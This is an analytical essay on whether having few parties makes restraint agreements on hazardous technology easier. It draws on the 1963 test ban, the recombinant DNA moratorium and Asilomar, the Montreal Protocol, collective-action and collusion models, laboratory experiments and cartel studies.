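# Industry concentration and past agreements to restrain hazardous technology

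## The three agreements and how to count the parties

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms, laboratories or states account for most of an activity. Writers on dangerous technology often argue that the fewer parties are able to do a hazardous thing, the easier it should be for them to agree on a limit and keep to it. A restraint agreement can be a treaty, a pause or any other shared rule by which the parties limit themselves. Three examples recur in the literature: the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, the 1974 pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA (together with the Asilomar conference that ended it), and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

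The claim is common, but the evidence that its supporters cite is thin. *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Loke) looked for cases in which private actors had limited a risky technology with little help from government. It found six worth studying and listed a small field or industry among five conditions that seem to make such efforts more likely. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) includes the size of the field among eleven factors that participants and observers have credited for that meeting's success. For recombinant DNA, both rely only on the astronomer Martin Rees. He thought that scientists would find a voluntary consensus much harder to reach now for two reasons, only the first of which concerns the field's size: their community is larger, and competition is more intense, partly because of commerce.

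### What each agreement restrained

Radioactive fallout was the hazard that led to the 1963 treaty. In March 1954 the United States exploded a device at Bikini atoll in the Pacific that yielded about 15 megatons of TNT instead of the expected eight. The fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. Talks on halting tests began the next year and took eight years, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union opened the final round in Moscow on 15 July 1963, initialled a text ten days later and signed it on 5 August. It took effect on 10 October. The three governments gave up nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but kept the right to test underground, provided that no radioactive debris crossed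 their borders.

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 biologists could put such molecules into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some worried about what might escape. The open letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and those that would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signers admitted that they were judging a potential risk and had few data. Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,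 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules, a milder restraint that let the work resume. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the American research, issued guidelines based on those rules in July 1976.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy stratospheric ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists discovered a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Delegates adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It committed its parties to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then to cut it by 20 per cent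 from July 1993 and by 50 per cent from July 1998. It also provided for a freeze on three halons, a related group of chemicals, and gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) lists 46 signatories, of which 24 states and the European Economic Community signed on the first day. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

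### Three different small numbers

"Few parties" can refer to the number able to do the hazardous thing, the number who negotiate the terms, or the number who must comply for the agreement to work. Discussions of these cases often treat the three counts as the same, but they differ within each agreement.

| Agreement | Able to do it | Negotiated the terms | Had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Four states | Three states | Three states at first, more than 100 later |
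| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A few laboratories at first, many soon after | 11 signers of the letter, then about 150 people at Asilomar | Any laboratory using the technique |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Fewer than half a dozen major firms, plus smaller ones | 55 states and the European Economic Community | Every state that ratified, and through it the local producers and users |

Four states had nuclear weapons in the summer of 1963, but only three of them negotiated in Moscow. The fourth, France, had tested its first weapon in February 1960. Limiting the talks to three was a choice, since governments had already discussed a test ban in a United Nations subcommittee of five countries from 1955, a conference of three from 1958 and a committee of eighteen from 1962. Many more states eventually joined the treaty. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a short summary of the agreement, puts the signatories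 at 116. Most of them had no nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by promising not to test. The treaty's amendment rule reflects this difference by requiring a majority of all the parties that includes each of the three original ones, who thus kept a veto however many others joined.

For recombinant DNA, even the number of capable parties is uncertain. The completed experiments that Berg and colleagues cited came largely from the laboratories of Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer, David Hogness and Ronald Davis, all of whom signed the letter. By that count, very few people could do the work, and they were restraining themselves. But the letter also mentioned several groups planning to start, and Boyer's methods had made the technique far easier. Newcomers could come from a wide pool. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes molecular biology as spread across leading universities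 and research centres on two continents, with the largest number of workers in the United States.

The number of negotiators at Asilomar depends on what counts as negotiating. Five organisers drafted the recommendations and, as Grace recounts, hoped to present them as their own statement without a vote. The participants insisted on a vote and approved the draft by a large majority. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) notes that almost a third of the participants came from outside the United States. It also quotes Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zürich, on a suspicion among Europeans that the Americans were creating a "closed shop" by obtaining the first results and then asking everyone else to wait. Whether or not the suspicion was fair, it shows why the gap between the counts matters, since a pause that a few leaders propose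 may look quite different to the larger number who have to observe it before they have had a turn.

In Montreal, the makers of CFCs were companies, but the negotiators were governments. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put the number of major producers at fewer than half a dozen. The conference's final act, in UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), lists 55 states and the European Economic Community as participants. DuPont's Canadian company and the Chemical Manufacturers Association attended as observers. The treaty binds states, which then had to control the firms on their territory. It covers consumption as well as production, so even a country without a CFC factory had something to give up. The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, and the ratifying states had to account together for two-thirds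 of world consumption in 1986.

Unlike the parties to the two treaties, the participants at Asilomar were individuals who could speak for their own laboratories but could not commit a government. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) draws this contrast between the meeting, organised by individual scientists, and the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty among states that took effect a month later.

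The three negotiators in Moscow and the handful of CFC producers are natural examples for the claim that small numbers help, but the first is a count of negotiators and the second is a count of capable parties. Montreal had many negotiators, and the test ban left out one in four capable parties. Someone who doesn't choose beforehand which count should matter can find a small number to credit in almost any successful agreement.

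### Measures of concentration

Economists have two standard measures of market concentration. The four-firm share is the combined market share of the four largest producers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all producers, which is 10,000 for a monopoly.

An invented industry A has six firms, with shares of 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4 per cent. Its four-firm share is 40 + 25 + 15 + 10 = 90 per cent, and its HHI is 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 36 + 16 = 2,602. In industry B, also with six firms, one has 75 per cent and the other five have 5 per cent each. The four-firm share is again 90 per cent, but the HHI is 5,625 + (5 × 25) = 5,750, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest firm. If *n* firms are equal in size, the HHI is *n* × (100/*n*)², or 10,000/*n*. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI therefore gives an equivalent number of equal firms, which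 is about 3.8 for industry A and 1.7 for industry B.

These measures suit an industry such as made-to-order synthetic DNA, in which Loke reports that four companies had 80 per cent of the market. But they need a common unit of output, and they reflect danger only if harm grows roughly in proportion to that output. CFCs meet both conditions fairly well. The Montreal Protocol multiplies the quantity of each substance by its estimated power to destroy ozone and adds up the results, so a producer's share of the total is roughly its share of the damage.

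For nuclear tests and gene-splicing experiments, a list of the states or laboratories that could carry them out, and how soon, is more informative than a concentration index. A laboratory that did one per cent of the world's recombinant DNA experiments could still have made a dangerous organism. Market shares also describe what parties are already doing, whereas a restraint agreement has to account for parties that could start. China's share of nuclear testing was zero when the three powers signed in Moscow, and it exploded its first bomb fourteen months later.

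### The rival explanations

At least five other causes could account for the same successes. The most obvious is the availability of substitutes. Chemical companies had identified alternatives to CFCs by the early 1980s, and the nuclear powers could test underground. Another is public alarm, which was high over both fallout and the ozone hole. A third is the threat of regulation. Many of the scientists at Asilomar wanted to forestall legislation, and a law professor's talk on the last evening made them fear lawsuits. DuPont expected strict American rules on CFCs if the industry did nothing.

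Ease of checking compliance mattered most visibly in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear test ban to environments that both sides believed they could already monitor. A dominant leader may also have helped. DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, and the NIH could withhold money from American biologists who ignored its recombinant DNA guidelines, although no funder enforced the earlier moratorium.

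Some of these causes overlap with having few parties. A few test sites are easier to watch than hundreds, so concentration might help by making an agreement easier to check, and it would then be wrong to credit one cause and dismiss the other. In other cases, concentration matters for reasons other than ease of agreement. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the Montreal Protocol required political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives together. Concentration appears in their account mainly because a few large producers stood to profit from the new rules.

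### Why three successes are not enough

People remember these three agreements because they succeeded, and cases chosen by their outcome can mislead. Suppose there have been 40 hazardous activities, 30 with few parties and 10 with many, and that restraint succeeds one time in ten regardless of the number of parties. There would be three successes among small groups and one among large groups. Someone who looked only at the successes would find that three-quarters involved few parties, even though the number of parties made no difference. The uneven split is realistic because new and expensive technologies usually begin with few parties. To learn whether concentration helps, one also needs to examine the small groups that failed to agree and the large groups that succeeded.

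Loke's survey partly addresses this, because it includes efforts that failed. Loke uses failed efforts in nanotechnology and synthetic biology as a contrast when arguing that visible risks and the support of journals matter, but the passage on small fields has no such comparison. Loke is also openly unsure how far the findings generalise from six cases, many of them from biotechnology.

There are also more explanations than cases. All three agreements succeeded, so comparing them cannot identify which of their common factors were responsible. It can still show that a factor is unnecessary. For example, neither superpower could dictate terms to the other in 1963, so a restraint agreement does not need a dominant leader.

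Changes over time within a single case can be more revealing. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union negotiated over a test ban almost continuously from October 1958 to January 1962 and failed. In July 1963 the same three governments reached agreement in ten days. The number of parties had not changed, so it cannot explain the different outcomes. One change was that Nikita Khrushchev now accepted a ban that left out underground tests, an arrangement his government had rejected the year before.

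## Why fewer parties should find it easier to agree, in theory and in experiments

Having fewer parties might make agreement more likely, but it does not guarantee it. Three governments argued for years before they agreed on a test ban. Economists have offered several reasons why smaller groups should find it easier to agree, mostly from studying groups that share the cost of something useful to all of them, and firms that try to keep their prices high. The reasons depend on different features of a group, and experiments have supported some more than others.

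### Olson's argument about group size

The best-known argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). It concerns collective goods, which benefit every member of a group, including those who did not help provide them. Air without radioactive fallout is an example. If one state kept testing nuclear weapons while others stopped, its people would still breathe the cleaner air. That state would be a free rider, a party that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself.

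Olson thought that large groups would provide too little of a collective good, because each member receives only a small fraction of the benefit its own contribution creates and because organising many members is harder than organising a few. Members of a small group can also see when others fail to contribute and respond, while in a large group nobody notices one missing contribution.

Olson gave special attention to "privileged" groups, in which one member gains enough from a collective good to pay for it alone. If a good costs 100 and is worth 300 to the whole group, a member who receives 40 per cent of the benefit gets 120 and will pay the full cost even if nobody else helps. If ten members share the benefit equally, each gets 30 and none will pay alone, although the good is worth three times its cost. Olson also noted that privileged groups can be unfair to the large member, because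 once that member has paid, the others have little reason to contribute.

This part of the argument depends more on how unequal the members are than on how many there are. A group of 500 may be privileged if it has one dominant member. Three equal members who would each gain 80 from a good costing 100 are not a privileged group, because none of them would gain by paying for it alone. This suggests that a party may limit its own use of a hazardous technology without any agreement if it causes much of the danger and also suffers much of the harm.

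Olson was less definite about groups that have no such member but are small enough for everyone to watch everyone else. In these groups, the outcome depends on whether members can make their contributions conditional on one another's. He described this in words and did not prove that conditional contributions work only in small groups. Later economists tried to work out how small a group has to be.

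### How patient the parties must be

Firms that agree to keep prices high face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if all cooperate. Each firm will undercut the rest if they compete only once, but when they compete repeatedly, the fear of losing future profits may hold them to the agreement.

Suppose *n* equal firms sell the same product. If they all keep the agreed price, they earn a total profit of 1 in each period, or 1/*n* each. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost 1 in that period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit from then on.

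How a firm weighs these outcomes depends on its discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next period's payoff compared with today's. Keeping the agreement is worth

(1/*n*) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / [*n*(1 − δ)].

Cheating is worth 1, so the firm keeps the agreement if 1 / [*n*(1 − δ)] is at least 1, which means that δ must be at least 1 − 1/*n*. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) gives this as the standard formal basis for the belief that fewer firms collude more easily.

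| Equal firms | Each firm's share of the profit | Lowest discount factor | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.80 | 25% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.95 | about 5% |

The last column expresses the same condition as a maximum interest rate per period, 1/(*n* − 1). Two firms will keep the agreement even if they value money now twice as much as money one period later, a rate of 100%. Twenty firms will keep it only if their rate is about 5% or less. A firm that cheats takes the whole market however many rivals it has, but its reward for keeping the agreement shrinks as the number of firms grows.

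A "period" here is the time the other parties need to notice a breach and respond. If firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year and cheating takes a year to discover, at most 11 of them can sustain an agreement. If it takes a month, the limit rises to about 126. In this formula, easy checking can therefore make up for a much larger number of parties. It is also one of the rival explanations for the success of the test ban.

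When firms have unequal shares, the smallest is the most tempted to cheat, because a firm with a share *s* of the profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − *s* to keep to the agreement. In the previous section's industry A, the smallest firm, with 4 per cent of the market, would need a discount factor of 0.96. In industry B, which one firm dominated, the small firms would need 0.95. The HHI of industry B is more than twice as high, but its agreement would be almost as fragile. In Olson's argument, a dominant party makes restraint easier because it may act alone, but it helps much less when an agreement needs every party to comply.

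The formula also depends on the assumption that a cheating firm can supply the whole market. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, cite standard models of competition in which larger groups need less patience to cooperate, and conclude that theory implies no general relationship between group size and the patience required.

### Barrett's model and the credibility of punishment

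If the parties are patient enough, the condition above allows an agreement of any size. Two hundred countries could cooperate as well as two, which is hard to reconcile with Olson. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that the problem is whether the punishment is credible. The threat to abandon an agreement forever deters cheating only if the others would carry it out. But governments can meet and talk, and after a breach they would all do better to forgive the offender and start again, so a government that expects forgiveness has little reason to fear the threat.

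Barrett therefore sets a stricter test for a self-enforcing agreement, which is one that each party prefers to keep even though no outside authority can compel it to. The parties called on to punish a violation must prefer to do so as a group as well as individually.

In the model, each of *N* identical countries either cooperates or defects. If *z* of them cooperate, each defector receives *bz* and each cooperator receives −*c* + *dz*, where *c* is the cost of cooperating, and *b* and *d* are the benefits that a defector and a cooperator receive from each country that cooperates. Barrett assumes that *c* is greater than *d*, so a country that cooperates alone is worse off, and that *d* is at least as large as *b*.

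A country that defects has to make amends by cooperating for a period while all the others defect. During that period each of the others receives *b*, because only one country is cooperating. If they waive the penalty and everyone cooperates, each receives −*c* + *dN*. They will insist on the penalty only if *b* is at least −*c* + *dN*, which gives the limit

*N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*.

Barrett works three examples:

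- With *b* = *d* = 3 and *c* = 4, the limit is 7/3, so at most two countries can sustain full cooperation. Two countries get 2 each by cooperating, and the injured one gets 3 by exacting the penalty, so the threat is credible. Three countries would get 5 each by cooperating. The two injured ones would rather have 5 than 3, and they forgive.
- With *b* = 2, *d* = 3 and *c* = 10, the limit is 12/3, or four countries. These payoffs meet all of Barrett's conditions for a dilemma only in groups of six or seven, so in either group full cooperation fails.
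- With *b* = *d* = 1 and *c* = 149, the limit is 150 countries.

The punishment is less credible in larger groups because the punishers also hurt themselves. While they defect, they lose the benefit of one another's cooperation, and this loss grows with every member, while what they receive from the offender stays the same. With the payoffs of the first example, each member of a group of ten would have to give up 26 to receive 3. Barrett also shows that letting only some of the countries punish cannot raise the limit.

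The same inequality implies that large groups can cooperate fully only when they have little to gain. Each country's gain from full cooperation is −*c* + *dN*, which cannot exceed *b*, the benefit that a defector gets from one other country's effort. In the third example, each of 150 countries bears a cost of 149 and receives benefits of 150, a net gain of 1. If cooperation became twice as valuable, with *b* = *d* = 2, each would gain 151, but the limit would fall to 75 countries and full cooperation among 150 could not be sustained. Barrett places the ozone treaty among the cases with a small total gain because, in his view, the industrial countries wanted a ban whatever others did.

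A second version of the model assumes that countries are free not to sign but always keep the promises they do sign. With the payoffs of the first example and five countries, two sign and three stay out. Each signatory gets 2 and each outsider gets 6. The limit remains even though signatories keep their promises, and when *b* equals *d* it is the same as before.

Depending on the payoffs, three parties can be too many to cooperate fully and 150 can be few enough. To credit an agreement's success to its small number of parties, we would also need to know what each party stood to gain. Barrett's model assumes identical countries, however, and its limit on the number of parties applies only to full cooperation, so it leaves open how far a large group could get with partial restraint. The evidence that forgiving breaches undermines agreements is also weak. Fonseca and Normann cite two sets of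 experiments in which players could renegotiate after a breach. Agreements on price became more likely in one, and cooperation did not fall in the other.

### Experiments with two to nine players

In a laboratory, researchers can change the number of parties while keeping much else the same. In most of the relevant experiments, students run imaginary firms and are paid according to the firms' profits. In Cournot markets, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In Bertrand markets, each firm chooses a price, and customers buy from the cheapest. Researchers usually treat the Nash equilibrium, in which no firm can gain by changing only its own choice, as the benchmark for no collusion.

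Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran Cournot markets with two, three, four and five firms. They found some collusion between two firms, while three firms tended to produce the Nash quantity. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive, and some came close to perfect competition. Earlier studies had not been able to distinguish collusion among three firms from collusion among four. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, did so with a meta-analysis of past experiments and two new experiments, which had 368 participants. Collusion fell from two firms to three, and again from three to four. The difference between three and four appeared in both Cournot and Bertrand markets, whether or not the firms were identical.

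These results concern tacit collusion, in which firms hold back from competing without an explicit agreement. Parties to a restraint agreement can talk, and communication changes the results. Fonseca and Normann set up Bertrand markets with two, four, six or eight firms, with six markets of each size. Each market had 300 simulated customers willing to pay up to 100 for one unit. Production cost nothing, and the firm with the lowest price took the whole market. The players could not communicate in the first phase, but in the second the same groups could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round.

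| Firms | Average price without messages | Average price with messages | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 |

Larger groups charged less in both phases, so group size mattered even when the players could talk. But eight firms with messages did slightly better than two firms without them. Four firms gained the most from talking, because two firms already managed some restraint without it and eight struggled to keep an agreement. Prices in the eight-firm markets also fell as the second phase went on.

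The discount-factor condition predicts these results poorly. After 20 rounds, each phase had a 5/6 chance of continuing to another round, which works like a discount factor of 0.83. By the formula, up to six firms could sustain a high price, but eight could not. Yet four firms failed to do so without messages, while eight firms with messages kept more than half of the maximum price. The 20 guaranteed rounds make the comparison less exact, but the pattern suggests that the players had more trouble settling on a common plan than resisting the temptation to break one.

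The benefits of talking also lasted after communication ended. Fonseca and Normann ran six more four-firm markets in the opposite order, with messages first. The average price was 89 while the players could communicate and 67 afterward, compared with 6 in the four-firm markets that began without communication. Practice alone did not produce this effect, since groups that never communicated still had an average price below 6 in their second phase.

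Adding a firm to a market usually also changes how much each firm gains by cooperating. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, tried to separate the effect of the number of firms from the effect of these incentives. They first ran ordinary Cournot markets with two and four firms, then adjusted markets with two, three and four firms. In the adjusted markets, profits depended on the average output of a firm's rivals instead of their total output, so the payoffs from colluding, competing and betraying a collusive group were the same at every size. They also relabelled the choices so that the collusive output did not fall on an eye-catching number such as 10. The experiment had 360 participants, and each group played 20 rounds.

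In the ordinary markets, pairs produced 1.02 times the Nash quantity and groups of four produced 1.30 times, consistent with the usual finding that smaller groups compete less. In the adjusted markets, the ratios were 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 for two, three and four firms, and neither output nor profit differed significantly with the number of firms. Reversing the labels on the choices had a larger effect than adding firms. Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that the effect found in earlier studies came from changes in incentives or in the salience of certain choices, not from the number of firms itself.

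Martínez-Martínez and Normann also kept incentives constant but reached a different result. Their players faced repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In the basic version, each player earned 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. These payoffs did not depend on group size, so the lowest discount factor that could support cooperation was always 0.5. The games ran in continuous time and ended at random, after a minute on average. The 142 participants each played 21 of them, about half with a choice to cooperate or defect and half with a slider that allowed anything in between.

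When the players had only the simple choice, pairs cooperated 57 per cent of the time and groups of nine 13 per cent. Groups of four or more rarely got everyone to cooperate at once. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more as they played more games, but larger groups did not. Giving people the slider greatly reduced cooperation, although it might seem to help them build trust in small steps.

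Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the effect of group size to strategic uncertainty, the risk that a player takes by cooperating without knowing what the others will do. If each of the others cooperates with probability 0.9, a member of a pair has a 90 per cent chance of facing a cooperator. In a group of nine, the chance that all eight others cooperate is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. If one defection is enough to end cooperation, a player may sensibly stop cooperating before anyone has cheated.

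Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Hanaki and Masiliūnas used groups of at most four and a fixed number of rounds. In their adjusted markets, even pairs produced close to the Nash quantity, so there was little collusion for additional firms to reduce. The other experiment is consistent with this last explanation, since group size had a weaker effect under payoffs that made cooperation rarer.

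Experiments on contributions to a shared fund give less support to Olson's argument. Hanaki and Masiliūnas describe a 1988 study in which people contributed less in groups of ten than in groups of four, but only when each person's return from a contribution was also lower in the larger group. Martínez-Martínez and Normann's review includes a study of 1,110 participants in which groups of up to 100 contributed more than groups of ten.

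The experiments support the claim that extra parties make cooperation harder when they reduce what each party gains from restraint, or make each less confident that the others will show restraint. A larger number of parties does not automatically have either effect, so the experiments do not support a general rule that fewer is easier. Communication can also do a great deal to increase parties' confidence in one another. Most subjects were students playing for small sums, so the group sizes at which cooperation broke down are weak evidence of where it would break down among governments or companies.

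### What happened to real cartels

Cartels, groups of firms that agree to fix prices or divide a market, offer evidence from outside the laboratory, with much larger stakes. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveyed studies covering more than a century of cartels. The cartels' average life was between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the sample, with a typical figure of about five. Many collapsed within a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and a few survived for decades.

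Concentration should make collusion easier because coordination is simpler and each firm has more to gain. But Levenstein and Suslow found no simple relationship between concentration and collusion. Among cartels that the United States prosecuted, 52 per cent of those with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 per cent of the larger ones. Legal American export cartels were more likely to form in less concentrated industries. However, three studies found that cartels lasted longer when their members controlled more of the market. In a sample of 151 British industries, collusion became more common as concentration increased, then less common at the highest levels.

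Some of this confusion may come from which cartels end up on record. Prosecutors may find it easier to catch conspiracies with many members. An industry with only two or three firms may not need to conspire, which would fit the finding that four firms gained more than two from exchanging messages. A successful cartel can also make its industry less concentrated by keeping weak firms in business. The British study suggests that the decline at the highest levels of concentration may also occur because very concentrated industries tend to have unequal firms, which find it harder to agree.

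Large cartels usually had an organisation to hold them together. In the modern international cartels that Levenstein and Suslow examined, a trade association or a government played a key role whenever there were more than about half a dozen firms. These bodies collected sales and price figures, which let members check on one another without watching every rival themselves. Swedish brewers spent about a decade in mostly unsuccessful talks before they formed a cartel in 1894 with better means of control. A second cartel, from 1906, lasted fifty years and had between 23 and 193 member breweries at different times, far more than any of the experiments would suggest. Where the law restricts trade associations, cartels have been much more likely to succeed in concentrated industries. Concentration and organisation seem to be partial substitutes, so small numbers matter most when the parties lack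 an institution to coordinate them.

According to the 2006 survey, cartels failed most often because of entry (the arrival of new parties able to do the restrained activity) and disputes over the terms, although economists have usually seen secret cheating as the main threat. Members sometimes get better at bargaining with experience, but the longer prices stay high, the more incentive and time newcomers have to enter.

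A later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), examined 81 international cartels. On average, they had 7.4 members and lasted 8.1 years. Where figures were available, the four largest firms held an average of 75 per cent of the industry. Antitrust authorities ended almost 80 per cent of the cartels. Cheating was the main cause of collapse in only six, although many others continued for years despite cheating. All 81 had been convicted in the United States or the European Union, so the sample cannot show how many concentrated industries never formed a cartel, or formed one that went undetected.

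A count of the parties to an agreement can miss the firms that matter most, because outsiders can quickly undo it. Chinese producers outside the vitamin B6 cartel increased their share of the world market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993. In 1994 the cartel's members concluded that it was no longer viable and gave it up.

The 2010 study also offers evidence on punishment, which is the only thing that sustains agreements in the models. About a third of the cartels had rules for compensating members that sold less than their quota, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. This may only mean that troubled cartels resort to punishment, and a threat that works never has to be carried out. Still, the cartels that lasted put more effort into sharing information and correcting imbalances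 than into price wars.

### Why price-fixing is an imperfect model of safety restraint

Members of a cartel keep the profits while their customers pay higher prices. In a safety agreement, the parties that hold back bear much of the burden, and most of the benefit may go to people outside the agreement. A laboratory that postpones an experiment gets some protection from an accident but risks losing a discovery to a rival. It does not receive a share of a common profit, so the 1/*n* in the discount-factor condition has no neat equivalent. These differences could make restraint harder to sustain than a high price, unless the parties fear the hazard themselves or, like some CFC producers, expect to profit from the limit.

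Governments prosecute price-fixers, but they can support a safety agreement by inspecting laboratories, fining polluters and writing the agreement into law. Barrett warns against applying the model of treaties to firms for a related reason. Firms that may legally cooperate can sign a contract and sue over a breach, so their agreement need not be self-enforcing. Firms that collude illegally cannot negotiate openly, so it is less plausible that they would all agree to forgive a cheat.

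The models also assume that a breach is small and that there is always another round. A firm that undercuts its rivals gains one period of extra profit, and the others can then respond. With hazardous technology, however, one experiment might do permanent harm, and the first to develop a powerful technology might gain a lead that no later punishment can reverse, as models of AI races often assume. Even patient parties will defect if the gain from defecting once is large enough. Retaliation also affects outsiders differently. A price war gives customers cheaper goods, but a state that answered an atmospheric nuclear test with its own would expose everyone to more fallout.

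Finally, cartels deal in quantities that members can measure and trade. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that had sold more than its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from those that had sold less. Governments could arrange something similar for tonnes of CFCs, but not for a forbidden experiment, because the laboratory cannot unlearn the result.

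## Bargaining and verification among three nuclear powers, 1958 to 1963

A government that has tested a nuclear weapon keeps what it learned, whatever its rivals do. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union therefore spent most of their test-ban talks arguing about how each could know that the others were not testing in secret. By the summer of 1958 they had a workable way to check for explosions in the open air, but they never agreed on one for explosions underground.

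### The experts' conference of 1958

Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to determine whether monitors could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for American intelligence officers, describes the conference as effectively a meeting of two sides. The Americans, British, French and Canadians formed a single team. The Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian delegates only presented papers that Soviet scientists had apparently written.

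The experts agreed that a worldwide network of posts could detect almost any explosion above ground of one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) or more. Such an explosion gives off sound waves, a radio signal and radioactive debris that drifts for thousands of kilometres. An explosion deep underground may give off only seismic waves, which look much like those of a small earthquake. The network would identify at least 90 per cent of seismic disturbances of five kilotons or more, but perhaps 100 a year would remain unidentified and might require a site visit. The visiting team might need to drill many hundreds of feet to prove that a test had taken place.

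Western scientists wanted a network of about 650 posts to cover underground tests down to one kiloton, while Soviet scientists wanted 100. When the West proposed a five-kiloton standard instead, the Western estimate fell to 160–170 posts and the Soviet estimate rose to 130. The Soviet side then accepted the Western figure.

### The Geneva talks and the moratorium

The day after the experts finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two powers did the same. All three hurried to complete their planned tests before political talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, count fourteen Soviet explosions in less than four weeks, and report that the American effort came to be called "Operation Deadline". By then the United States had announced 174 tests, the Soviet Union 53 and Britain 21. The moratorium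 that followed rested only on each government's statement that it would stop testing, without a treaty.

The Geneva conference held 353 meetings. Much of the early argument concerned who would decide when to send inspectors. The Western plan called for routine inspection of events that the network could not identify, while the Soviet government wanted a veto over each inspection. The organisation in the Western plan would have had a staff of about 10,000, more than twice that of the United Nations Secretariat.

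In January 1959 the Americans announced that new data made underground tests harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Soviet negotiators refused to reopen the technical question. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) explains that the American estimate of the number of small Soviet earthquakes was much too high. Soviet scientists had rightly challenged it, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the mistake.

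Both sides nevertheless made concessions. In April 1959 Eisenhower offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone. Khrushchev rejected it, but the next month he suggested getting around the veto by fixing a yearly number of inspections that nobody could block. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had outlined a treaty that would ban all but the smaller underground tests, with a moratorium on those. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium for their leaders to settle in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

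The moratorium lasted until September 1961, but confidence in it faded earlier. In April, CIA director Allen Dulles could not tell Kennedy whether the Soviet Union was testing secretly, and said that detecting a small test would be a matter of luck. According to the JFK Library, Kennedy's advisers feared that the Soviets were testing secretly and pressed for new American tests. This resembles the strategic uncertainty in the experiments on larger groups, where players may stop cooperating before anyone has cheated. Here the uncertainty arose between two sides, because neither could see what the other was doing underground.

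The Soviet government resumed testing on 1 September, during a crisis over West Berlin. A week later a Soviet diplomat told an American official that his government was reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and to the more advanced American weapons programme. American acoustic sensors had detected the first explosion almost immediately. On 3 September Kennedy and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan responded by offering a ban on atmospheric tests without international inspection, which Khrushchev refused. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September and atmospheric tests the following April.

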